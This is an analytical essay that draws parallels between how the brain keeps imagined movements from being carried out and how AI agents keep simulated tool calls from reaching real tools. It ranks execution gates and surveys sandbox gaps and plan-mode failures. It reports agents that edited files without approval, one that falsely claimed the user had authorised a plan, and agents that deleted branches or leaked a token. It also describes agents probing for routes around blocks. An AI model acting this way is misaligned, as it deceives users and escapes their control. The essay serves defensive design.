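A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch, and the size of the muscle's response indicates how excitable the path from cortex to muscle is. According to Guillot and colleagues, imagery increases the response in the muscles that the imagined movement would use and leaves it unchanged in others. When people imagine bending and straightening an elbow, the biceps responds more strongly only during the imagined bending. These results fit a specific command that stays below threshold. They are hard to reconcile with a general brake on the motor cortex, which should shrink the responses of uninvolved muscles.

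The signal from the pulse passes through both the cortex and the spinal cord, so researchers use reflexes to tell their contributions apart. To produce an H-reflex, they stimulate a nerve in the limb. The signal travels to the spinal cord and back to the muscle without passing through the brain. In one experiment, imagining a bend of the wrist increased the response to magnetic pulses but left the H-reflex unchanged, and several later studies found the same. The extra excitability therefore seemed to come from the cortex, and little of it seemed to reach the spinal cord.

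Other results contradict this. When people imagined pressing a pedal hard with one foot, their H-reflexes and tendon reflexes increased sharply. Gandevia and colleagues found that imagery sometimes activated the motoneurons and even the stretch sensors inside the muscles, and concluded that imagining a planned task may amount to performing it unintentionally. Signals from some imagined movements thus reach the spinal cord, perhaps mainly from those involving strong effort. The reflexes stayed the same or increased, whereas a block like atonia would have weakened them.

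### After-effects of imagining

Inhibition is difficult to observe directly, so Rieger and colleagues looked for its aftereffects. If imagining a movement suppresses the motor system, some of that suppression should persist briefly and slow the next movement.

Twenty-three students sat at a board with two start buttons, one for each hand, and four target buttons, two for each hand. On every trial, a circle showed which target to reach for, and its colour showed whether to make the movement or imagine it. For both real and imagined movements, the students released the start button at the beginning and pressed it again at the end, so that imagined movements could be timed. Reaction time ran from the appearance of the circle to the release of the button, and movement time from the release to the final press.

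| Situation | Result | Interpretation by Rieger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining a movement | Movement time of 878 ms after a real movement, 930 ms after an imagined one | Global inhibition persists after imagery |
| Making a movement | Reaction time of 492 ms after a real movement, 538 ms after an imagined one | Mostly the cost of switching tasks, perhaps some global inhibition |
| Moving again after a real movement | Same hand starts faster than the other hand | The hand is still activated |
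| Moving again after an imagined movement | Same hand starts more slowly than the other hand | Inhibition specific to the hand |

The last two rows are the most informative because imagery left the opposite after-effect to execution. If imagery were only weak execution, it should have left a weaker version of the same after-effect. Rieger and colleagues concluded that imagery involves both global inhibition and inhibition of the particular hand, and found no evidence for the explanation based on weak activity alone.

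They also rejected inhibition of the exact action, but the evidence for this is weaker. When students imagined two movements in a row, they were faster to repeat the same reach than to send the same hand to its other target, which is evidence against such inhibition. But when a real movement followed an imagined one, the exact repeat was slowest. To explain both results, Rieger and colleagues suggest that the target itself becomes associated with not moving, which would help a second imagined reach and hinder a real one. However, each target belonged to only one hand, so the real reaches can't distinguish an effect tied to the target from one tied to the action.

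Another difficulty is that every "imagined" trial began with a real movement, because the student had to lift a finger or hand off the start button and then keep it from going further. Some of the inhibition may come from stopping a hand that was already moving, and pure imagery might need less of it.

### Looking for the source of the inhibition

Brain recordings suggest some places where inhibition might originate. Angelini, Calbi and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Inhibition during Overt and Covert Actions*, recorded electrical brain activity in 15 people while they pressed a button, held back from pressing it, or imagined pressing it. Imagining the press engaged the pre-supplementary motor area and the right inferior frontal gyrus, two frontal regions that also help to cancel real actions, though the timing differed. Imagining an action also differs from cancelling one because the person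 never intended to perform it, whereas someone who cancels an action was ready to perform it.

Yoo, Oxley and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct Neural Correlates Underlie Inhibitory Mechanisms of Motor Inhibition and Motor Imagery*, scanned 11 people who prepared to imagine a movement, such as flexing an ankle or leaning back, and then either imagined it or received a cue not to. During imagery, different movements activated different parts of the supplementary motor cortex and the primary motor cortex, and the order of the signals suggested that the supplementary motor cortex influenced the primary motor cortex. When participants were cued not to imagine the movement, the posterior parietal cortex became active regardless of the movement, and activity in the two motor areas fell below its resting level.

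Yoo and colleagues interpret this as specific inhibition during imagery and general restraint when people abandon it. The claim about general restraint is more convincing, because a scan shows that one region probably influences another but not whether it excites or inhibits it, so during imagery the supplementary motor cortex could be passing on the content of the imagined movement.

### Action without execution, or a form of working memory

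Jeannerod's wider theory was that an imagined movement is a real action that lacks only its execution. If so, imagery should use much the same brain areas as movement. In the main rival theory, the motor-cognitive model, imagery and movement share early planning, but imagery then depends on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind and manipulate it.

*Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory* (Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) compares the two theories using 697 published brain-imaging studies. It maps the regions consistently active in each kind of task and measures their overlap. Working memory tasks activated 60% of the imagery network, while real movement activated 28%.

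Those figures are weaker evidence against Jeannerod than they appear, because the working memory network is about two and a half times as large as the movement network. Even if the whole movement network had lain inside the imagery network, it would have covered only 69% of the imagery network. When the researchers trimmed all three networks to about the same volume, the imagery network's overlap was 36% with working memory and 32% with movement. A difference of four percentage points is little reason to prefer one theory over the other.

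The location of the overlaps is more useful. In the trimmed networks, imagery resembled movement mainly in areas that deal with sensation and motor control, and resembled working memory in frontal and parietal areas. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was active during imagery and working memory but not during movement. Some researchers think this region stops the imagined movement from being carried out. Van Caenegem and colleagues think it more likely that the region keeps the movement in mind, citing two experiments. People took longer to imagine a movement, but not to make one, when they did mental arithmetic at the same time or when magnetic stimulation disrupted the region. Because these experiments interfered with imagery, they are better evidence for the motor-cognitive model than the overlaps are.

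Neither kind of evidence shows what the primary motor cortex does during imagery. Imai, Shinozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Shared neural representation between motor execution and kinesthetic imagery*, mention a survey in which only 18% of 122 studies detected activation there. They suspected that average activity was the wrong measure, so they looked at the pattern of activity instead. Ten men tapped with one of four fingers of the right hand in the scanner and later imagined the same taps. The researchers trained one program to identify the finger from brain activity during real taps and tested it on imagined ones. They trained another on imagined taps and tested it on real ones.

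Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. In the part of the left motor cortex that controls the right hand, accuracy averaged 32.7% over both directions, and in a second group of 14 men on a different scanner it averaged 37.5%. Muscle activity in the first group was no higher during imagery than at rest, so small finger movements are an unlikely explanation. Average activity in this area rose clearly during real taps but not during imagery, even though the area carried some information about the imagined finger.

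The accuracy is low, and the program trained on real taps did not reliably recognise imagined ones in the first group. But the result replicated in a new group, and it supports part of Jeannerod's theory, since an imagined tap shares something with a real tap of the same finger. Imai and colleagues call the two "partially similar, but not equivalent". Imagery seems to combine a faint version of the motor pattern with the effort of keeping it in mind. "Action minus execution" leaves out that effort and doesn't explain how the execution is removed.

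One proposal is that the process stops within the motor cortex. Imai and colleagues describe a study by Persichetti and colleagues in which imagery increased blood volume in the upper layers, which receive input from planning areas, but not in the deep layers, which send commands to the spinal cord. In an opinion letter, Lebon and Neige object that many studies have found changes further along the path, beyond the cortex's output cells. The stronger reflexes during imagined foot presses are one such change. The output layers may stay inactive when people imagine a light tap, but they probably don't always.

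### A patient whose imagined movements were real

If the brain holds back imagined movements, some brain damage should release them. *The man who executed “imagined” movements* (Schwoebel, Boronat and Coslett, 2002) describes a patient, CW, with lesions in both parietal lobes. When CW imagined moving a hand, the hand moved without CW being aware of it, which in an agent would be called an execution leak.

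The left hand's movements during imagery were also more accurate than CW's deliberate ones. This was not true of the right hand, and CW could still imagine movements properly only for the left. Schwoebel and colleagues explain this with the forward model, which predicts the consequences of a motor command much as a world model predicts the result of an agent's action. They suggest that imagery can rely on these predictions alone, while a deliberate movement also requires the brain to compare them with incoming sensations and update its estimate of the hand's position. In CW, the predictions for the left hand seemed intact, but the updating seemed damaged.

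The single case of CW is enough to show that imagining a movement can produce a command that carries it out accurately. This counts against the idea that imagery is only weak activity, although the damage might have amplified a signal that is normally weak.

The case can't show where the inhibition comes from. CW had damage to both parietal lobes, which contribute to attention, the sense of where the limbs are and imagery itself. The lesions may have destroyed a source of inhibition. Guillot and colleagues mention a magnetic stimulation study in which part of the parietal lobe appeared to inhibit the motor cortex during imagery. Alternatively, the lesions may have made it harder for CW to distinguish imagining a movement from attempting it, so that CW was trying to move without realising it. A single case also can't show how often such damage has this effect.

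CW was unaware of moving. Schwoebel and colleagues suggest that CW either paid no attention to the sensations from the moving hand or attributed them to something else. Anyone relying on CW's own account would have concluded that the hands stayed still. For the same reason, an agent's report that it only simulated an action is weak evidence that it did not act, and the executor's log is better evidence.

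### Patterns that don't drive the muscles

In the explanations so far, motor activity is either weak or blocked. A group of neurons can also be highly active in a pattern whose effects on the muscles cancel out.

Suppose that two neurons in the motor cortex both excite the same muscle, which contracts when their firing rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, in spikes per second, add up to more than 65:

$$m = r_1 + r_2 > 65$$

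Movements A and B are two reaches that both use this muscle and differ in other muscles, which the example leaves out.

| State | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Drive $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Imagining A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Imagining B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Making A | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Making B | 25 | 45 | 70 |

When the person imagines A, the first neuron fires ten more spikes and the second ten fewer, so the muscle receives the same input as at rest. Neuroscientists say that such a change lies in an *output-null* direction. Changes that raise both rates together lie in an *output-potent* direction and drive the muscle. The difference between the two rates shows which movement the person has in mind (+20 for A and −20 for B), and their sum determines whether it happens. Average activity is the same during imagery as at rest, which is one possible reason Imai and colleagues found a pattern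 without a rise in the average.

If imagining A were instead a half-strength version of making it, the rates would be 32.5 and 22.5 and the drive would be 55. The muscle would still not move, but the drive would be only 10 below the muscle's threshold, compared with 25 below for the output-null pattern.

An output-null pattern can fail if the connections change, because it is null only for a particular set of them. If the first neuron's connection to the muscle doubled in strength, imagining A would produce a drive of 2 × 30 + 10 = 70 and move the arm. Imagining B would produce a drive of only 50, too little to move the arm, so a test using only B would not reveal the problem.

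The idea comes from research on how animals prepare movements. In 2014, Kaufman and colleagues reported recordings from monkeys that had learned to reach for targets along straight or curved paths. The monkeys saw the target, then had to wait for a signal before moving. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Lebedev (2017) explains that activity in the motor and premotor cortex changed with the direction of the coming reach during the wait, yet the muscles showed no response, even though both areas send fibres to the spinal cord. The standard explanation was that the activity was too weak. Kaufman and colleagues proposed that it lay in output-null directions. Lebedev considers the model potentially important but argues that it appears to contradict some earlier results.

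A null space would make a separate gate unnecessary. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* (2013) reports on a search for inhibitory neurons in the motor cortex that might act as such a gate. The search found none, though these cells could be rare or hard to record from. Later work has found separations like the null space elsewhere. In *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* (2019), the same neurons contributed to signals for both arms, but the two signals lay in different directions of neural activity. Researchers could test whether small unwanted contractions of the left arm coincide with small shifts into the left arm's directions, as they should if activity for the right arm is null for the left. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (2024) describes activity that builds up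 before licking in directions that don't drive the movement.

The brain uses separation by pattern in some motor systems and a physical gate in others. Eye movements depend on a brainstem switch with known wiring that keeps the eyes still until it is time to move, according to *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (2020).

A monkey waiting to move intends to move, so waiting differs from imagining. Dekleva and colleagues therefore recorded from the human motor cortex during real and imagined wrist movements. According to a summary by Van Caenegem and colleagues, the activity fell into three sets of directions at right angles to one another: one common to movement and imagery, one found only in movement and one found only in imagery. Activity in the imagery-only set changed over time much as activity does during a real movement, but it was output-null.

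*Decoupling simultaneous motor imagination and execution via orthogonal ECoG neural representations* (Pollina, Struber and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar arrangement, found with electrodes on the brain's surface, which record the summed activity of many cells. The participant, a 34-year-old man with an incomplete spinal cord injury, could still reach and bend his wrist back, and he both made and imagined each movement. The researchers divided his brain activity into the same three sets of directions and tested how well they could distinguish the two movements using each set.

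| Directions | Number | Share of variation in real movement | Share of variation in imagery | Correct for real movements | Correct for imagined movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 13 | 23.5% | under 2% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Shared | 4 | 75.9% | 65.3% | 85.0% | 68.0% |
| Imagery only | 20 | under 2% | 33.1% | 39.7% | 81.7% |

(Guessing would give 50%. The two scores below 50% probably result from how the researchers constructed the directions.) The exclusive directions also let a computer decode a real movement and an imagined one when the man performed both at the same time. So a person might be able to control a device by imagining movements while using an arm for something else.

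However, about two thirds of the variation in imagery was in the shared directions, where direction can't be what keeps the arm still. This shared activity must be weaker during imagery, have no effect on the muscles even in real movement, or be blocked further down. Pollina and colleagues also defined their directions by when activity occurred, without measuring what it did to the muscles, so the "imagery only" directions aren't necessarily output-null. Separation by pattern is probably part of the reason imagined movements stay imagined, but on this evidence it isn't the whole reason.

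### Inner speech and a device that might overhear it

Talking silently to oneself is also a form of imagined action. Some people who can no longer speak clearly use speech brain-computer interfaces, which record from the motor cortex and turn attempts to speak into text or sound. If inner speech looks like attempted speech in these recordings, the device might output words the person meant to keep private.

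In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) examined this risk in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had severely impaired speech, and the fourth could move only his eyes. Each of seven short words produced similar patterns of activity whether the participants attempted to say it or said it silently. The patterns were smaller for inner speech, about half the size in one woman.

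A device trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance in all three people tested. Kunz and colleagues also built an interface for inner speech, which got 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

Researchers could decode some inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. As two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, a decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to increase. Free thought was much harder to decode. When one man thought about things like song lyrics, the decoder produced an average of 22.3 words per prompt, mostly gibberish, and it still produced 5.8 when he was told to clear his mind.

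The similarity of the word patterns fits the idea that inner speech is too weak to trigger movement. But the researchers had recorded attempted and inner speech in separate blocks, and the neurons' average firing rates drift over time, so they couldn't tell whether the averages truly differed. They repeated the experiment with the two kinds of speech in random order and found a consistent shift between them, which they call the *motor-intent dimension*. To calculate it, they average the activity for all attempted words ($c_{\text{att}}$) and for all inner words ($c_{\text{inn}}$), and take the direction from one average to the other:

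$$v = \frac{c_{\text{att}} - c_{\text{inn}}}{\lVert c_{\text{att}} - c_{\text{inn}} \rVert}$$

They can then remove this direction from any recording $x$:

$$x_{\text{res}} = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

In the two-neuron example, the average rates are (35, 35) for the real movements and (20, 20) for the imagined ones, so $v$ raises both rates equally. Removing the component along $v$ turns the rates for making A (45, 25) and for imagining A (30, 10) into (10, −10). An observer could still distinguish A from B but could no longer tell whether the person was moving.

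The recordings showed a less extreme version of this. Without the motor-intent dimension, a decoder recognised the words about as well as before but confused attempted and inner speech significantly more often. The shift between attempted and inner speech was about as large as the differences between words in three participants, and larger in the fourth. It was also present in the man who could move only his eyes, so the brain represents an attempt differently from imagination even when neither produces any movement.

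Kunz and colleagues mention several possible reasons why inner speech normally stays silent. The motor-intent dimension may act as a gate, the activity may be too weak, or the gate may be further down the motor system. A signal can reliably distinguish two states without controlling either, so the fact that the motor-intent dimension does this doesn't show that it is the gate.

The researchers could still use the difference between attempted and inner speech to build a safeguard. In the first of two approaches, they trained a decoder on both kinds of speech and labelled all the inner speech as silence. They counted any other output during inner speech as a failure. The decoder output silence for inner speech with high accuracy and recognised attempted speech about as well as a decoder with ordinary training. They tested this only on stored recordings, and the inner speech consisted of sentences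 that participants had been told to say silently, so the method may work less well on spontaneous thoughts.

That approach doesn't help someone who wants to communicate by inner speech, because it would block all of it. Kunz and colleagues therefore added a lock. The device produces no output until it detects the silently spoken keyword "chittychittybangbang", which few people are likely to think by accident. One woman tested it live with 40 sentences, using each once with the keyword and once without. The device responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials, or 98.75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 93.2% to nearly 100%. Its decoding was far less reliable than the lock, with 43% of the words wrong once it was unlocked.

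Everyday use would be harder because most of a person's inner speech isn't meant for the device. In the test, half of the sentences began with the keyword, and the researchers had configured the language model for that proportion. If the error rate stayed at one in 80, a thousand silent sentences a day would produce about a dozen mistakes, though with so few trials the true rate could be much higher or lower.

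The keyword also travels through the same channel as the thoughts it protects, so a user who remembers the phrase or imagines using the device might unlock it by accident. Agima's end-of-reasoning marker has the same weakness, since the model writes the marker itself. A physical button would avoid the problem, but many people who need such a device can't press one.

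## Blocking simulated calls from reaching real tools

An agent's builder can run the simulation in a separate world model, in a copy of the real environment, or in the agent's own text, whereas a speech implant has to pick up private thoughts and attempted words from the same patch of cortex. The builder can also choose what blocks a simulated call if the agent sends it to a real tool anyway.

### A separate world model

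Ganapavarapu and Patel's agents send their calls to a world model throughout planning, so a builder can leave the real tools disconnected until the program has selected a plan.

The language model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* simulates a terminal without being connected to a real one, so a simulated deletion removes no real files. The paper suggests using it for professional work where nobody can practise on the real system because the operations are irreversible. Prompts can also set the simulated conditions. One describes a machine with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, on which a software package downloads normally and then fails to unpack.

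Simulation requires extra computation. Ganapavarapu and Patel's agent without a simulator used an average of 49,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per task, while the highest average among their simulating agents was 302,000.

A simulated call looks like a real one, so the surrounding program can still send it to a real tool by mistake. In Ganapavarapu and Patel's code, the world model is an optional setting that is empty by default. If a builder extended this code to call the real tool whenever the setting was empty, forgetting to set it would cause an execution leak on every simulated call. It would be safer for the program to stop with an error.

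Simulated calls could also reach real tools during replanning. Ganapavarapu and Patel's procedure lets an agent revise its plan when a real call fails, though they left this out of their experiments because of the expense. If the agent ran new simulations to revise its plan, the real tools would already be connected.

The simulator may also have its own tools. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, the world model is itself an agent that looks up rules, reads its memory of the episode and tries out state changes before submitting one. Its tools work on a record of the simulated environment, so using them is safe. But if a builder gave such a simulator an unrestricted shell, the simulator could change the real machine even if the planner had only requested a simulation.

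### A copy of the environment

An agent can run its commands in a copy of the real environment, such as a virtual machine with the same files. Because the commands actually run, the agent sees the error messages they produce and learns about settings that a world model might guess wrongly.

Commands run in the copy can affect the original through anything the two share. For example, a copied configuration file may contain a working password for the company's database, which a command in the copy can use to change real records. A shared folder or an open network connection causes the same problem.

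The isolation around a copy can also have gaps. NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.71-2* lists the changes in a July 2026 version of Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal. One fix applies the file rules of the agent's sandbox (a restricted area for running commands) to requests that go through a language server, a helper program that analyses code. Before the fix, the rules evidently did not cover these requests, some of which can rename things across a project.

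Other gaps in sandboxes are deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the coding agent Claude Code can retry a command outside its sandbox, in some cases only after the user approves. This helps when the sandbox has blocked legitimate work, but a simulated command should never be retried outside the sandbox.

### The agent's own text

Agima, the system in *Train An Imaginative Agent*, plans its moves in one stream of text and images. The program then executes the chosen moves exactly as the model imagined them:

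$$a_{t+j} = \hat{a}_{t+j}$$

Here $\hat{a}_{t+j}$ is the move that the model imagined for step $t+j$, and $a_{t+j}$ is the move that the program makes.

Because one model does everything, it can reconsider a move at any point in a plan. On four-box Sokoban puzzles of one difficult type, training on examples that try and reject alternative moves raised the success rate from 22% to 32%. However, only the end-of-reasoning marker prevents the rejected moves from being played in the game.

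Further training can weaken this protection. Reinforcement learning changed the format of Agima's plans, and a parser that relies on the old format may mistake a rejected plan for the chosen one. The reward for solving puzzles also does little to discourage harmless leaks, because a stray move doesn't lower the reward if the puzzle still gets solved. In one setting, Agima received the real board only once every five moves, so a misread plan could do a lot of damage before the model could detect the error.

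Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, avoid executing imagined text. Their agent decides how many steps to look ahead, and it and a separate world model then take turns to extend an imagined trajectory $\hat{\tau}_t$. In the version that needs no extra training, the agent reflects on this trajectory and writes a new action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, \text{Reflect}(\hat{\tau}_t))$$

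The policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses the action $a_t$ from the current state $s_t$ and the reflection. The program never has to extract a command from the simulated trajectory $\hat{\tau}_t$, so it can keep all of it away from the parser. On a set of simulated household tasks, this version succeeded 35.7% of the time with a small language model, compared with 17.1% for an agent that reasoned and acted without the world model. The agent can still misread the reflection and choose the action it had just found harmful.

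Simulated calls have the fewest ways to reach real tools when the agent uses a separate world model, provided that nobody connects that model to the tools. A copy of the real environment gives more accurate results but takes more work to isolate. Simulated calls are hardest to contain when the agent writes them in its own text, because its real calls come from the same output.

### Ranking the gates

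An execution gate checks the agent's output before it reaches the executor. The table ranks four kinds of gate from most to least reliable at blocking simulated calls when the model makes a mistake.

| Gate | What it does | How a simulated call can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials or network | Leaves the simulation without passwords, keys or a connection to real systems | Someone gives it access by mistake |
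| Separate call types | The program accepts only simulation calls until the execution phase begins | A builder misclassifies a tool, or the model can switch phases |
| Dry-run flag | Asks the real tool to preview an action without performing it | The model omits the flag, or the tool ignores it |
| Instruction | Tells the model not to act yet | The model forgets or misreads the instruction |

The first gate works even if the model can't distinguish simulated calls from real ones at all, because a program without the database password can't delete the database's records. But the simulation also can't read live data, so someone has to supply a recent snapshot.

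Separate call types are nearly as strong if the surrounding program controls the phase. If the model chooses between "simulate" and "execute" for each call, as in the notation of Qian and colleagues, the gate keeps the parser from confusing the two but can't detect when the model picks the wrong one.

Developers also have to classify each tool by whether it changes anything. *Plan mode (Phase 79.1)*, the documentation of a small open-source agent, describes a program that won't start if any tool is unclassified. A forgotten tool then causes a crash on the developer's machine, which is much better than letting a simulated call change something on the user's.

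Shells are especially hard to classify. rune's *Plan Mode*, which describes another small coding agent, warns that a supposedly read-only shell can hide changes in redirected output, nested commands, and aliases. Instead of a shell, rune offers narrow tools for tasks such as checking a repository's status. It also blocks Model Context Protocol tools by default because it can't check what they do, but users can allow the ones they trust.

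A dry-run flag is riskier because leaving it out by mistake turns a preview into a real action. Builders can reverse the default, so that every call is a preview unless it includes an explicit "execute". The executor could also add the dry-run flag to every call during the simulation phase, so that the model doesn't have to. Even then, the real tool receives every simulated call and has to handle the flag correctly.

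An instruction takes almost no effort to add and reduces the number of calls that the other gates have to block. But it isn't enough on its own, because it fails when the model errs, which is when a gate is needed.

A second language model can also review actions before they run and block some of them, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It would probably have stopped the leaked deletion of old backups in the server example. Anthropic built it after incidents in which overeager agents deleted remote branches of code, uploaded an engineer's access token and attempted changes to a production database.

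Those agents were trying to act, and the classifier looks for actions that are dangerous or go beyond the request, but a leaked simulated call may do neither. If an agent simulates three versions of an email the user asked for, a classifier might reasonably approve all three, and the recipient would get three emails. The classifier works better if the surrounding program also indicates whether the agent is simulating or acting. It is more reliable than an instruction, since it doesn't rely on the planning model to comply, but less reliable than a fixed rule, since it can misjudge a call.

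### Tool calls inside reasoning

Many language models write their reasoning between markers before the answer. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, looks for tool calls only in the final output, according to its documentation example *OpenAI Chat Completion Tool Calls With Reasoning*. A deletion call that a model writes in its reasoning therefore does not run.

LM Studio, a program for running language models on a personal computer, accidentally broke this rule through the same parser fault as in the server example. Its release notes for 18 March list a fix for "unintended parsing of tool calls within reasoning blocks" (LM Studio, 2026). Another program still has to run the calls that a parser extracts, but an agent without further checks will run them all.

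*Fix Qwen3 reasoning tool calls embedded inside think* (ZenoAFfectionate, 2026) reports the opposite problem, in which Qwen3.5 sometimes puts a call meant to be executed inside its reasoning. vLLM then ignores the call, and the agent gets no result. The proposed patch searches the reasoning for complete tool calls and moves them to where the parser will find them.

One user tried the patch on a related model, and clean results rose from about 20% to 40% in a test of 20. Another complained that agents failed at random without it. vLLM had not adopted the patch by late May 2026.

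The problem affects more than one model and program. jatseng-ai's *reasoning* reports that GLM-5.1 also puts tool calls inside its reasoning once the prompt exceeds about 8,000 tokens. LocalAI's *Interleaved Thinking with Tool Calls* describes a similar fault in llama.cpp, another program for running models, with two recent Qwen models.

ZenoAFfectionate's patch would be dangerous in an agent that simulates in its own text. The patch recognises calls by their form, so it can't distinguish a call the agent has rejected from one it has accepted. If the agent writes a call to delete the backups in its reasoning and then decides against it, the patch would still forward the call.

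To avoid this, builders could give imagined calls a format that no real tool accepts, much as some imagined movements take the form of brain activity that doesn't drive the muscles. Alternatively, the program could refuse any call that appears only in the reasoning and prompt the model to repeat it in the answer. This adds a step, but the program doesn't have to infer whether the call was meant to run.

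### Planning modes that changed files

Many coding agents have a planning mode, in which the agent should read files and write a plan but change nothing else until the user approves. For example, GitHub (2026) added one to Copilot CLI in January. This planning usually involves no world model, so an unwanted edit resembles an execution leak but isn't strictly one. But here too, the builder has to let the agent think about an action without performing it.

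In December 2025, the programmer Armin Ronacher found that Claude Code's plan mode repeatedly reminded the model not to edit anything but left the editing tools available (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*). Ronacher had expected the tools to become read-only. The model seemed to use one of the editing tools to write its plan, and it could enter and leave the mode itself. Ronacher found no enforcement beyond the reminders, so plan mode counts as an instruction in the ranking above.

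In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that its built-in agent edited files in planning mode before approval. The company replied that the fault was model-specific and recommended Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5 over Gemini 3 Pro. A fixed program that blocked edits would block them for every model, so Cursor's restriction seems to have depended at least partly on the model following instructions.

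The thread *Plan mode triggers code changes*, about a version from February 2026, supports the same conclusion. Cursor's representative acknowledges that the mode's limits don't reliably hold, especially in long conversations, and suggests starting a new chat or wording requests more carefully. The user tried both without success.

A third thread, *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, describes an agent that started work without approval and falsely claimed that the user had written an instruction to implement the plan. A gate that looks for approval in the conversation can therefore fail if the model invents the approval. It's safer to have the user approve by clicking a button and have the program record the click somewhere the model can't write.

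Bug reports like these make it hard to defend relying on an instruction alone to block real tool calls during planning. They can't show how often planning modes fail, since nobody counts the sessions in which they work.

Companies have since added firmer limits. Arya_Bhatt, who had persuaded Cursor's agent to write files while planning, asked in *Better access management when agent in different mode* for file permissions that depend on the mode. According to the reply, planning mode now edits only Markdown files, a simple text format. This restriction is loose, because a project's documentation and its standing instructions to agents are often Markdown files too. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a stricter design, in which the agent can use only some of its tools and can modify no files except its own plans.

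Copilot CLI's planning mode has blocked built-in tools from changing the user's files since the July 2026 version listed on NewReleases. It still allows external tools and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, both of which rune blocks. A planning agent might therefore still change a record in a connected database.

Claude Code now blocks edits until the user approves a plan, except in sessions where the user could switch to "bypass permissions", a mode that skips nearly all checks. Anthropic explains that the exception applies whenever this mode is available, even if it isn't on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. If users of those sessions switch to planning, the model still has instructions not to edit, but Claude Code doesn't block its edits.

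### Two gates with a shared weakness

Suppose that 50,000 simulated calls a day would reach real tools if nothing stopped them. One gate that misses 1 call in 1,000 would let through 50 a day. If a second gate is equally good and fails independently, both miss the same call only once in a million:

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

That is 0.05 leaks a day, or one every 20 days.

Gates often fail together, however. Let $p$ be the share of calls that each gate misses, and $\beta$ the share of those misses that come from a cause affecting both gates. The chance that a call gets past both is

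$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers calls that both gates miss independently. With $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that.

| Gates | Share of calls that leak | Leaks per day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| Two, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
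| Three, with a tenth of failures shared by all | about 1 in 10,000 | 5 |

The second gate still prevents nine leaks in ten, but leaks are a hundred times more frequent than they would be with independent gates. A third gate with the same weakness prevents almost no further leaks. $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.001 for shared failures to cause no more leaks than independent failures that happen to coincide, so it is worth looking for shared causes before adding gates.

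An average of five leaks a day can also be misleading. When both gates fail from a shared cause, it is often a setting that stays wrong until someone notices. If one setting disabled both gates for 53 minutes a year, the yearly total would be about the same, but all the leaks would come within an hour and there would be no leaks on any other day.

Claude Code's bypass setting is a shared cause of this kind because three gates depend on it. When bypass mode is available, planning mode stops blocking edits, and most shell commands run during planning without a classifier check or a request for approval. Rules that forbid particular tools still apply in every mode, so a user who needs bypass mode can keep some protection by writing such rules.

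Two safeguards can also fail together because both depend on the model. An instruction not to act and a dry-run flag that the model has to add both fail if the model loses track of whether it is simulating. Two checks in separate programs also fail together if both rely on the same label and that label is wrong. Removing credentials and enforcing call types is a better pair, since a confused model can't bypass either, although a single engineer could misconfigure both. REM atonia, the muscle paralysis that keeps sleepers from acting out their dreams, also seems to rely on more than one mechanism.

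### Blocking too much

Adding gates also makes legitimate calls more likely to fail, because any one gate can stop a call. If each of two gates wrongly blocks 1 real call in 100, about 2 in 100 will fail.

Planning modes have also blocked many actions they were supposed to allow. In *Plan mode cannot edit plan files (.plan.md) even though it's supposed to*, a Cursor representative confirms that the agent sometimes can't edit its own plan. One suggested workaround is to switch to the mode that allows all edits, which removes the protection.

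*Explore sub-agents silently cannot complete file-writing tasks (e.g. write to `/tmp`)* describes a main agent in Cursor that asked read-only helpers to save their findings in temporary files. Cursor blocked the writes, so the helpers put their findings in their final messages instead, and the main agent failed because it couldn't find the files. A scratch folder that only the helpers and the main agent can use would have solved this without letting the helpers write to the project.

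A gate can block tools the agent needs while leaving it others that can do damage. Arithmomaniac reports in */plan mode strips tool set to 4 tools* that an earlier version of Copilot CLI cut the agent's tools from about 47 to 4 when it entered planning mode. The agent could no longer collect results from its background helpers, so some of their work was lost. It also gave wrong explanations, such as that the missing tool might never have existed. Yet one of the four remaining tools was PowerShell, a shell that can change or delete files. The number of tools a gate removes is therefore a poor measure of its strength.

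Silent blocking makes these failures worse. If the program tells the agent which tool it blocked and when the tool will be available again, the agent can wait or find another way. Without that message, the agent may report the task as impossible or keep trying alternatives until it finds one the gate doesn't cover.

People also get tired of approval gates. Ronacher usually gave Claude Code full permissions and stopped using its planning mode because early versions kept asking for approval anyway. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, such as one that allows any Python program.

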